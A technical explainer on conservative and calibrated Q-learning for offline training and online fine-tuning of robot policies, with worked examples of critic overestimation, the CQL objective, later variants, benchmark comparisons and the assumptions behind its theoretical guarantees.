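# Conservative and Calibrated Q-Learning for Fine-Tuning Robot Policies, and the Limits of Their Safety Guarantees

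## Offline training, online fine-tuning and why a learned critic overestimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a method for training a robot, or another machine that acts in steps, from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for settings where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), that prepares the trained robot for further practice. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward instead of examples of the right answer.

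Conservative and calibrated Q-learning are pessimistic, meaning they deliberately give actions low value estimates where the recorded data gives little support. This counters a fault in the ordinary method that becomes serious once the robot can no longer try things out.

### A peg-insertion task

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a Franka research arm with seven joints to fit a plastic block with pegs into a frame with matching holes. They had about 17,000 recorded steps, or roughly half an hour of movement at the arm's ten commands a second. The recordings came from an earlier training run with some human help, so they include both good and bad attempts.

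The robot first learned through offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings like this one, with no new interaction. After this stage, it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. It then went through online fine-tuning, which continues training on data the robot collects by acting. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

The standard vocabulary fits this task easily:

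- The state is what the robot observes at one moment: the images from two wrist cameras and the arm's own position readings.
- The action is the command it sends next, a small movement of the gripper.
- The reward is a number that follows each action. Say it is 1 when the block is in and the attempt ends, and 0 at every other step.
- The discount factor, written γ, shrinks later rewards. Zhou and colleagues used 0.98, so an insertion 50 steps (five seconds) away counts for 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.
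- The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an attempt. With this reward it can never exceed 1.
- The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and the behaviour policy is whatever policy, or mixture of policies, produced the recordings.
- The critic, or Q-function, is a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s.

A policy that only copies good recordings can compound its own mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst-case bound for a policy trained on the correct action at every recorded state. If it errs at a rate ε in such states, its mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, because one mistake can take the arm into states the recordings don't cover, where it makes more. If the policy also gets corrections in the states it reaches itself, the mistakes grow only as Hε. For 100 steps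 and a one per cent error rate, these come to a mistake at every step without the corrections and one mistake in total with them. Copying also gives the robot no way to tell which mediocre attempts contained a good idea.

Robots get little practice during fine-tuning. In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) started from a grasping policy trained on 580,000 recorded grasps and adapted it to changed conditions using 25 to 800 new ones. A hundred grasps took about an hour. With the gripper shifted sideways by ten centimetres, the old policy succeeded 43% of the time, and 800 new grasps raised that to 98%. The new data may be only a thousandth of the old, so each wasted attempt has a noticeable effect.

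### The Bellman backup and the actor-critic loop

The critic is a neural network, and it needs something to train towards. Recorded returns would do, but they measure the behaviour policy, and the aim is a better policy than that. The usual way round this is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy π takes there. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side with the critic's own current estimate and uses the result as the target for the left-hand side.

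An actor-critic algorithm trains a critic and a policy (the actor) together:

1. The robot acts with its current policy and stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of records. For each one it takes an action a′ from the current policy at s′ and computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′).
3. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and that target.
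4. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q.
5. It starts again from the top.

Classical Q-learning has no separate actor and takes the largest Q over all actions in step 2. Searching every action exactly is impractical when movement commands are continuous, so the actor learns to find actions with high Q, which has much the same effect.

Zhou and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC) for the practice stage. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robot arms, builds on a descendant of SAC. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the actor's objective and adjusts its size automatically, so the policy keeps exploring instead of settling early on one action. The backup uses a slowly changing copy of the critic, which steadies the targets. SAC does not distinguish between actions that appear in the recordings and actions that don't.

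Offline training is this loop without step 1. The problem arises in step 2, where the state, action, reward and next state come from the recordings, but a′ comes from the policy. The recordings may contain no example of a′ being taken in the next state. Such an action is out-of-distribution, and the critic's value for it is an extrapolation.

### How maximising turns noise into optimism

Suppose the gripper hovers beside the hole, and the robot has five possible commands. The numbers are invented.

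| Command | In the recordings? | True value | Critic's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press slowly | yes | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Wiggle and press | yes | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| Tilt left | no | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Tilt right | no | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Slide fast | no | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |

The errors add up to zero, so this critic is right on average, but its maximum is too high. Its highest estimate is 0.80, for the fast slide, which is the worst of the five commands, while the best achievable value in that state is 0.60. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) argue in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that extrapolation errors need not be biased upwards, but that maximising over them produces a persistent upward bias.

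The backup then passes this error to earlier steps. The recorded step that led to this state has reward 0, so its target is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, when it should be 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588. The critic therefore learns a wrong value even for a step that is in the recordings. Discounting shrinks the error by only 2% per step, so ten steps before the hovering state, the estimate is still 0.65 instead of 0.49.

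Fresh errors arrive in the meantime. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as an inequality:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The left side is the critic's total error after k rounds, and δ is the new error from round k. If δ were 0.02 everywhere, the bound would approach 0.02 / (1 − 0.98) = 1, the full range of possible returns in the peg task. δ should be largest on unseen actions, since training never compares those estimates with anything.

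The same paper showed this in practice by running SAC on fixed expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The actual returns were negative while the critic's values were hugely positive, and adding more recordings did not fix this. The overestimated actions also tend to be extreme. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged 60 to 80% of the largest possible size, while the actions that maximised the learned critic were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. On a robot arm, that edge would be the biggest movement the controller accepts.

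Offline Q-learning can still work without a remedy for overestimation. Levine and colleagues cite a grasping system that learned a working policy from roughly 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably. Broad data plausibly helps because it leaves fewer actions unseen. But when Fujimoto and colleagues trained on a deliberately varied set of a million steps from a simulated hopping robot, the value estimates were still highly unstable. Half an hour of peg insertion yields far less data, and less varied data, than either study used.

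### Why acting corrects the error

If the robot starts training online with the critic in the table, it tries the fast slide and usually misses. The new records lower the estimate from 0.80 towards 0.20, and once it falls below 0.58 the policy switches to pressing slowly. Online training corrects overestimates because the policy tries the actions whose values are too high. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this can even be useful as a crude way of exploring.

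Offline, the fast slide keeps its 0.80. No record contradicts it, and each round of backups copies it further.

Another experiment by the same authors comes close to isolating the effect. Two agents learned the hopping task simultaneously, using the same algorithm and the same stream of data. One chose the actions that produced the data, while the other only watched. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable. The watching agent's diverged, and it performed much worse in every trial. Both agents had the same data, so a shortage of it can't explain the gap. However, the watching agent could never test its mistaken preferences by acting on them.

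This account leaves out errors caused by unfamiliar states. During offline training, the algorithm evaluates the critic only at recorded states, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. Once the policy controls the arm, the states can be unfamiliar too, as Levine and colleagues point out. A remedy for unseen actions doesn't necessarily work for unseen states, such as when a peg has slipped into a position that isn't in the recorded data.

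### Pessimism and two alternatives

Pessimistic methods change the value estimate itself. CQL adds a penalty during training that pushes down the critic's values for actions the policy favours and pushes up those for recorded actions. If the penalty took 0.50 off the fast slide, its value would drop to 0.30 and pressing slowly would have the higher value. But a pessimistic critic also rates an unseen action too low when that action really is better. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that such penalties typically stop the critic from generalising beyond the data, and ties the pessimism to a measure of uncertainty instead. The problem remains open, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using less uncertain actions in the backup.

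A different family of methods leaves the critic's objective unchanged and keeps the policy close to the data. TD3+BC adds a term to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, that pulls the actor's output towards the recorded action. AWAC trains the actor by imitation, but gives more weight to recorded actions that the critic rates highly. With a temperature setting of 0.1, pressing slowly (0.58) would get about 1.8 times the weight of wiggling (0.52), and the fast slide would get none, because the data contains no example of it to imitate. The weakness of these methods is that they depend on the behaviour policy, which produced the recordings. As the 2019 paper by Kumar and colleagues observes, if the behaviour policy moved almost at random, a policy that must resemble it will too, even where the data would support something much better.

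Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates the critic on an unseen action. It learns a separate value for each state from recorded actions only, using an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values. For the two recorded commands in the table, equally frequent, the plain average is 0.55, an expectile of 0.7 gives 0.562 and one of 0.9 gives 0.574. The backup uses the expectile, so the 0.80 never enters it. The policy is then trained by weighted imitation, much as in AWAC. Zhou and colleagues describe IQL's values as "not conservative at all". IQL has no need to push down the values of unseen actions because it never uses them.

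These approaches can perform similarly after offline training. On one simulated pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC all reached about half of the normalised maximum return. During fine-tuning, CQL's performance fell before recovering, while the other three improved slowly.

### Four things "safe" can mean

Words like "conservative" and "guarantee" suggest protection, and on a robot there are at least four different things to protect.

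Under the assumptions of CQL's central theorem, the critic's expected value for the policy is at most the policy's true value, so the critic does not overestimate the policy on average. This does not guarantee that the policy performs well. A policy that succeeds one time in five still meets the bound if the critic puts its value even lower.

**No drop below the starting policy.** Safe policy improvement means that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most a stated margin below the behaviour policy's. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a stricter version with no margin for problems with finitely many states and no randomness. Under those conditions, their method performs at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. A camera-guided arm pressing plastic against plastic meets neither condition, so the proof does not cover it. Once online fine-tuning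 begins, the natural baseline is the policy that offline training produced.

**Few failures while learning.** A robot can fail often during fine-tuning and still end up with an excellent policy. Regret measures the return lost along the way, compared with the best policy. For example, if return is the number of successes in 100 attempts, a policy that stays at 13 successes in 20 loses 35 compared with a perfect one, while a policy that fails 50 attempts in a row and then always succeeds loses 50. Cal-QL is designed to reduce regret, partly because trying out poor policies can be expensive or dangerous. But regret counts every failure the same, whether the peg stopped a millimetre short or went through the frame.

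A guarantee about return covers physical harm only if the reward penalizes it. In the peg task, an insertion that cracks the frame earns 1 and a gentle miss earns 0. Returns can also improve while contact gets rougher for a time. In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020), a robot learning peg insertion hit the holder more often as it straightened its path. On real arms, protection comes mostly from measures that don't depend on whether the critic is pessimistic. Luo and colleagues require the low-level controller, which turns the policy's commands into motor forces, to be safe enough for random actions, and they warn that too stiff a controller can bend the pins of a circuit board. Zhou and colleagues confine the gripper to a box around the hole.

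## How conservative Q-learning trains a pessimistic critic

In the peg example, subtracting 0.50 from the critic's estimate for the fast slide was enough to fix the critic. On a real task, nobody knows in advance which estimates are too high, so Kumar and colleagues build the penalty into the critic's loss. The change adds only about 20 lines of code to SAC.

### The objective, term by term

Ordinary offline training minimises the Bellman error, the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target y = r + γQ(s′, a′). CQL minimises this instead:

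$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

D is the recorded data, and the last term is the Bellman error as before.

The first term is the critic's average value for actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ at recorded states. Minimising it pushes those values down. μ should cover the actions the policy is likely to pick, so the simplest choice is the policy itself.

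The second term has a minus sign, so it pushes up the values of the recorded actions. The two pushes roughly cancel for actions that both the policy and the data favour, but only the downward push applies to actions that the policy favours and the data lacks. The penalty weight α sets the strength of both pushes relative to the Bellman error.

### A worked example with two actions

Take a single state where the attempt ends after one action, so the target is just the reward r(a). Let β(a) be the share of recordings that use action a. The part of the objective that involves Q(a) is then

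$$\alpha\,(\mu(a)-\beta(a))\,Q(a)+\tfrac12\,\beta(a)\,(Q(a)-r(a))^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives α(μ(a) − β(a)) + β(a)(Q(a) − r(a)) = 0, and dividing by β(a) gives

$$Q(a)=r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

With many states the same formula describes each round of backups, with the Bellman target in place of r(a). Here it is with α = 0.2 and a policy that picks the two actions equally often:

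| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, β | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share under the policy, μ = π | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True value, r | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| μ/β − 1 | −0.375 | 1.5 |
| Learned value, Q | 1.075 | 0.3 |

The critic estimates the policy's value as 0.5 × 1.075 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6875, which is below the true value of 0.8, as intended. But the common action's learned value of 1.075 is above its true value of 1.0, because CQL's pessimism applies to the policy's average value and not to each action. The next section gives the general bound and its conditions. For the behaviour policy, the estimate is 0.8 × 1.075 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.92, which equals the true value.

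Without the upward push, the values become 0.875 and 0.1. Both are now underestimates, but the policy's estimated value falls to 0.4875, far below its true value of 0.8. In this small example, the upward push only adds α to both values, so it doesn't change their order.

The upward push makes more of a difference with neural networks. On a dataset from a mediocre policy for a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that removing the push cut the return from 1,866 to 1,028. The critic underestimated the policy's value by about 7 with the push and by 157 without it. On a dataset that also included expert attempts, the return barely changed.

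### Widening the gap between common and rare actions

In the example, the true gap between the two actions is 0.4, and the learned gap is 0.775. Kumar and colleagues call this property "gap-expanding" and prove that, for a large enough α, the recorded actions' average lead over actions drawn from μ is larger in the learned critic than in the true values.

The wider gap makes the ranking of actions less sensitive to the network's errors. If the network overrates the rare action by 0.5, the error reverses the ranking when the gap is 0.4 but not when it is 0.775.

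"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested this on two hopping datasets by comparing the critic's values for recorded actions with its highest value among random ones. CQL generally gave the recorded actions higher values. With BEAR, the policy-constraint method from Kumar's 2019 paper, some random action usually had a higher value than the recorded one. On the expert data, this error kept growing during training, and the policy eventually got worse.

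The penalty favours the common action even when the rare one is better. If the rewards are swapped, so that the common action is worth 0.6 and the rare one 1.0, the learned values become 0.675 and 0.7. The rare action's true lead of 0.4 shrinks to 0.025. With any α above about 0.213, the critic ranks the worse action first.

The penalty depends on how often the policy picks an action compared with how often that action appears in the data, rather than on whether it appears at all. With the original rewards and a policy that always chooses the common action, the formula gives 0.95 for the common action and 0.8 for the rare one. The penalty lowers the value of the best action in the data because the policy picks it more often than it appears there. The penalty disappears only when the policy matches the data's proportions exactly.

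### Choosing which actions to push down

The policy changes throughout training, and fully retraining the critic for each new policy would be slow. Kumar and colleagues therefore let μ follow the critic. They choose the μ that gives the highest average Q, plus a bonus for entropy, which keeps μ spread over many actions. The solution is μ(a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), and substituting it turns the penalty into

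$$\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a))-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]$$

This version is called CQL(H), where H stands for entropy. The log-sum-exp smoothly approximates the maximum, so the penalty lowers the same high estimates that the backup would otherwise spread.

The net downward push on an action's value is the action's share under μ minus its share in the data. In the earlier peg table, with the two recorded commands equally common, the fast slide makes up 29% of μ and none of the data, so its value goes down. Pressing slowly makes up 23% of μ and 50% of the data, so its value goes up.

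These shares depend on the scale of the rewards. If every value in that table were ten times larger, the fast slide would have 85% of μ. Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes what CQL penalises. This is one reason an α that works on one task may be wrong for another.

The log-sum-exp also lowers an unseen action's value less strongly as that value falls, because the action's share of μ shrinks. With a fixed μ, nothing in the objective would stop the value from falling, because unseen actions have no Bellman error term to counteract the penalty.

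A second version, CQL(ρ), replaces the entropy bonus with a term that keeps μ close to a given distribution ρ, usually the previous policy. Then μ(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(Q(s, a)), and the penalty lowers a weighted average of the Q-values of actions the policy was already likely to take.

For a robot arm the sum over actions is an integral, and the algorithm has to estimate it from samples. Kumar and colleagues draw N = 10 actions uniformly at random and another ten from the current policy, and compute

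$$\log\left(\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim \mathrm{Unif}}\frac{\exp Q(s,a_i)}{\mathrm{Unif}(a_i)}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\pi}\frac{\exp Q(s,a_i)}{\pi(a_i|s)}\right)$$

Dividing by the sampling density corrects for some actions being more likely to be sampled than others. The uniform samples cover the whole range of actions, and the policy's samples add the high values that matter most.

This estimate gets noisy when actions have many dimensions. CQL(ρ) avoids the density weights and trained more steadily on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. It scored 55.8 on a pen-handling task with that hand, against 37.5 for CQL(H). But in a medium-sized maze with a walking robot, CQL(ρ) scored 4.6 and CQL(H) scored 61.2, so it's hard to recommend either version for all tasks.

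### Setting the penalty weight and the learning rates

α can be a fixed number, and Kumar and colleagues tried 5. They got better results by adjusting it during training with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while a constraint is violated. The constraint is that the CQL(H) penalty should stay below a threshold τ:

$$\min_Q\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\alpha\,(\text{penalty}-\tau)+\text{Bellman error}$$

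When the penalty exceeds τ, α grows and the pushes get stronger. When the penalty is below τ, α shrinks towards zero. On one medium-sized maze, the version that adjusts α reached the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 21% when α was fixed at 5. On a large maze, the rates were 15% and 2%. The differences were mostly smaller on the running and hopping tasks.

Someone still has to choose τ, and the results are sensitive to it. At τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the critic's values fell to around minus one million. At τ = 10, the values on some datasets of human demonstrations rose above one million, but τ = 5 worked on those datasets. Kumar and colleagues could detect these failures from the critic's values on recorded actions, without running the policy, which saves many trials on a robot.

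Fixed weights are still common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the usual range. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the calibrated variant with α = 1 on the simulated hand and α = 5 elsewhere, with ten sampled actions.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the critic's 0.0003. Their proof that the critic is pessimistic during policy learning requires the policy to change slowly, because the penalty targets the actions that the current critic favours, and a policy that changes quickly could come to favour different ones. A policy learning rate of 0.0001 did better on some tasks but badly on human demonstrations.

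The full algorithm for continuous actions is SAC's actor-critic loop without the acting step, and it typically runs for a million rounds. Only the critic's update is different. Once the algorithm has the Bellman targets for a batch of records, it continues like this:

1. At each recorded state, sample ten uniform actions and ten policy actions, and estimate the log-sum-exp.
2. Subtract the critic's value for the recorded action. The average over the batch is the penalty.
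3. Adjust the critic to reduce α times the penalty plus half the squared Bellman error.
4. In the Lagrange version, raise or lower α depending on whether the penalty is above τ.

The algorithm can also compute its Bellman targets by sampling ten policy actions at each next state, rather than one, and using the highest Q among them. This makes the targets more optimistic, but Kumar and colleagues found that it helped in the mazes and on a simulated kitchen robot. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also uses this method.

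### The 2020 results

Kumar and colleagues originally tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They compared it with plain imitation (behaviour cloning), unmodified SAC, and BEAR and BRAC, two methods that keep the policy close to the data.

| Dataset | Imitation | Best of SAC, BEAR, BRAC | CQL(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
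| Hopping, random and expert data mixed | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Hopping, mediocre data | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopping, random data | 9.8 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Medium maze (antmaze-medium-play) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze (antmaze-large-play) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 33.8 | 13.1 | 49.8 |
| Hand with pen, human data | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
| Hand with pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |
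| Hand moving an object, human data (relocate-human) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

In 2020, CQL made its largest gains over earlier methods on mixed datasets and in mazes. Finding a good route through a maze required combining parts of several poor recorded routes, and the earlier methods failed on the larger mazes.

Several of the results are weak in absolute terms. A score of 15.8 on the large maze means reaching the goal about once in six attempts, and a score of 0.2 on the object-moving task is a failure. On the cloned pen data, plain imitation beat both versions of CQL by more than 16 points, an exception to the paper's claim that only CQL improves on imitation for the simulated hand.

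### Attempts at milder pessimism

The swapped-reward example suggests that CQL can be too pessimistic to find good actions that are rare in the data. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained CQL on mixtures of random and expert recordings. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. This isn't conclusive, since the expert share shrank too, but it fits the worry that CQL stays too close to whatever is common in the data.

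The remedy multiplies the upward push by 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) grows with the distance between the policy and the data at that state, up to a cap. In the two-action example the distance is 0.5625. With a cap of 0.25, both values rise by 0.05, which raises the policy's estimated value from 0.6875 to 0.7375, closer to the true 0.8. Because both actions rise equally, their ranking doesn't change, and the correction can alter decisions only indirectly, by making some states look better than others. The full method also gives more weight to unusual recordings, which bears more directly on the problem.

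In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) blame the use of the same α in every state. Their example is driving data, in which nearly all drivers stop at a red light but merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A policy should copy the data closely at the light but copy only the better merges.

One experiment used a small maze with the same structure. The recorded moves were consistent in the narrow corridors and close to random in the wide rooms. CQL got stuck in the rooms because it copied the random moves too closely, but with a lower α it hit the walls in the corridors. No value of α worked in both places, even though α was tuned by running the policies in the maze.

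Their fix, CQL (ReDS), lowers the values of actions drawn from a mixture of the current policy and a second policy, which they train to find actions that are common in the data but poor. Poor actions then no longer get high values just for being frequent. This version reached the goal 80% of the time. Singh and colleagues also found that the standard D4RL datasets vary much less from state to state, which may be part of why CQL does well on them. Robot recordings from several operators or scripts are likely to be more like the maze data.

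*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) replaces the open-ended downward push with a target value for unseen actions, roughly the best value among the recorded actions in that state. In the peg table, the fast slide's value would fall from 0.80 to about 0.58, level with pressing slowly, and stop there. In practice, a generative model learns to imitate the recorded actions, the algorithm draws ten actions from it, and the highest Q among them becomes the target.

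This method averaged 79.2 over 15 D4RL datasets, against 68.9 for IQL and 67.3 for CQL. Its advantage was large on random data and absent on expert data, which would fit with CQL's pessimism mainly hurting when the recordings are poor. On random recordings of HalfCheetah, CQL scored only 17.5, below even plain SAC at 29.7. However, Lyu and colleagues tuned their own method's main setting for each dataset and ran CQL from its official code, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

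More recent methods adjust the pessimism in finer steps:

- *ACL-QL* (2024) learns a separate weight for every state and action, keeping the values between those of ordinary Q-learning and CQL.
- Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put an imitation term into the Bellman backup.
- Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, starts from IQL and makes it more cautious in states where several value networks disagree.

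UNIQ adapts its pessimism to each state, and it beat IQL on all nine datasets, with an average score of 85.2 against 81.6. But Upadhyay still had to choose, for each task, how much UNIQ subtracts when the networks disagree. A setting of 1.0 gave a score of 77.4 on one walking dataset and 13.7 on a hopping one.

### Where CQL stands in 2025 and 2026

CQL is no longer among the strongest offline methods. In Upadhyay's table it averages 78.3 on the nine datasets, a little above TD3+BC (76.4) and below IQL (81.6). ReBRAC, a carefully tuned extension of TD3+BC, averages 89.7, and EDAC, which trains many critics and lowers values where they disagree, averages 92.9.

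Small differences in tables like this don't mean much, because papers often copy scores from each other. For example, CQL scored 62.4 on the HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset in the 2020 paper. Lyu and colleagues got 75.6, with a standard deviation of 25.7 between runs, when they reran the official code on a newer release of the data. Upadhyay lists 95.6, from published benchmark summaries. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 62.4 again and reports 89.1 for its own method, which is higher than the first two CQL scores but lower than 95.6.

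Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, tried to make comparisons fairer. They rewrote the main algorithms in a common style and sampled each method's settings from its published range. They then simulated choosing the best policy from a limited number of noisy test episodes. A robotics lab would face a similar problem, since every test requires an attempt on the robot. No method won everywhere, but ReBRAC came top at some testing budget on five of nine datasets and IQL did so on four. The paper recommends those two as baselines.

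They also combined parts of earlier algorithms into a single configurable algorithm, but left CQL out because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". CQL was also slower, taking 9.8 minutes to train in their fast implementation, compared with 4.0 for IQL and 3.1 for TD3+BC. In CORL, an older and widely used library, CQL took three hours and IQL about one.

Some newer papers don't test CQL. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with ten others, not including CQL, on a newer set of tasks called OGBench. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) also leaves CQL out of its OGBench comparison. So there may be little direct evidence of how well CQL performs on these tasks.

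CQL's results are more worrying for robots that work from cameras. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects scores on simulated control tasks where the policy sees only images, and plain imitation generally beats CQL. In these tasks, the critic has to learn to interpret images and estimate values from the same limited data, which probably makes its rankings less reliable.

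CQL's critic can be useful apart from its policy. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) used several critics to adjust a frozen policy's actions. CQL's critic had the best average, but it improved on the unadjusted policy in only 4 of 12 cases. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which studies how to choose the recordings that most need reward labels, ran its method with CQL because its theory assumes a pessimistic learner. The method needed 4.4 to 13.7 times fewer labels than uniform sampling, both with CQL and with TD3+BC, which doesn't meet that assumption.

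## What the conservative Q-learning theorems guarantee and what they assume

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's critic does not overestimate values, either for single actions or on average over the policy's actions. They also prove that the resulting policy is at most a stated margin worse than the behaviour policy. The proofs are short and mostly extend the formula from the two-action example to many states. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions and in how large the margin is when calculated with actual numbers.

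A hat marks an estimate from data. Q̂ is the critic's estimate of an action's value, and Q is the true value. V̂ and V are the averages of Q̂ and Q over the policy's actions in a state.

### A lower bound for every action

Theorem 3.1 is about CQL without the upward push on recorded actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every recorded state,

$$\hat Q(s,a)\le Q(s,a)-\alpha\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{\mu}{\beta}\Big](s,a)+\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\Big](s,a)$$

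Here n is the number of records of an action in a state, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C depends on δ and on how noisy the rewards and movements are. P^π moves one step ahead under the policy. (I − γP^π)⁻¹ equals I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, so it adds up the discounted values of the term after it over the current step and all later ones. In words, the critic's value is at most the true value minus the accumulated penalty plus the accumulated sampling error.

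The proof sets the derivative of the objective to zero, as in the two-action example. Each round of backups then gives the Bellman target minus a penalty, αμ/β, which is never negative. The target can still be too high, because the data is a finite sample and may contain unusually good outcomes. A standard statistical inequality limits that error to C·R_max/((1 − γ)√n). If the penalty exceeds this limit at every state and action, the discounted sum of penalties also exceeds the discounted sum of errors, so a large enough α makes every learned value a lower bound on the true value. Without sampling error, any α above zero is enough.

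A bound like this can be true but not very informative. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, C = 1 and 10,000 records of every action in every state, the sampling error could be as large as 1 per step and 100 in total, which is also the largest possible return. An α that cancels this error has to subtract at least 100, so the critic's values could be too low by the whole range of returns.

### A tighter bound on the policy's value

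Theorem 3.2 restores the upward push. The bound now applies to the policy's average value in each recorded state:

$$\hat V(s)\le V(s)-\alpha\big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}D_{CQL}\big](s)+\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\Big](s)$$

$$D_{CQL}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\Big)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s))^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

In this theorem, n counts visits to the state. D_CQL measures how far the policy is from the data, and Zhang and colleagues identify it as the Pearson χ² divergence. The bound holds because the right-hand form is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers, so it can't be negative. It is zero only when the policy matches the data exactly. In the two-action example, D_CQL was 0.5625, so with α = 0.2 the penalty was 0.1125, the gap between the true value of 0.8 and the estimate of 0.6875.

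The upward push has to weight each action by its frequency in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that with any other weighting, the critic overvalues some policy even without sampling error. If CQL pushed up both actions in the example equally, the critic would overvalue a policy with a 65/35 split by 0.14α.

To cancel the sampling error in every state, α has to satisfy

$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\max_{s}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;D_{CQL}(s)}$$

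The threshold has D_CQL in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy. The table uses the two-action example, where the common action makes up 80% of the data, with γ = 0.99, C = R_max = 1, and 10,000 visits to the state.

| Policy's share for the common action | D_CQL | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5625 | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.0625 | 16 |
| 0.79 | 0.000625 | 1,600 |
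| 0.80 | 0 | no finite value |

More data lowers the threshold slowly. If the policy moves half as far from the data, keeping the same threshold takes 16 times as many visits.

The formula uses the worst state in the dataset, so the threshold is infinite if the policy matches the data at even one state. Robot data probably has many such states, for example when the only sensible action is to lift the gripper. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because penalties at later states can make up for a missing penalty at the current one. But if the policy matches the data at every state, there is no penalty, and the critic's estimate can be too high or too low by chance. Such overestimates are fairly mild, because they come from a finite sample of familiar actions and not from extrapolation to unseen ones.

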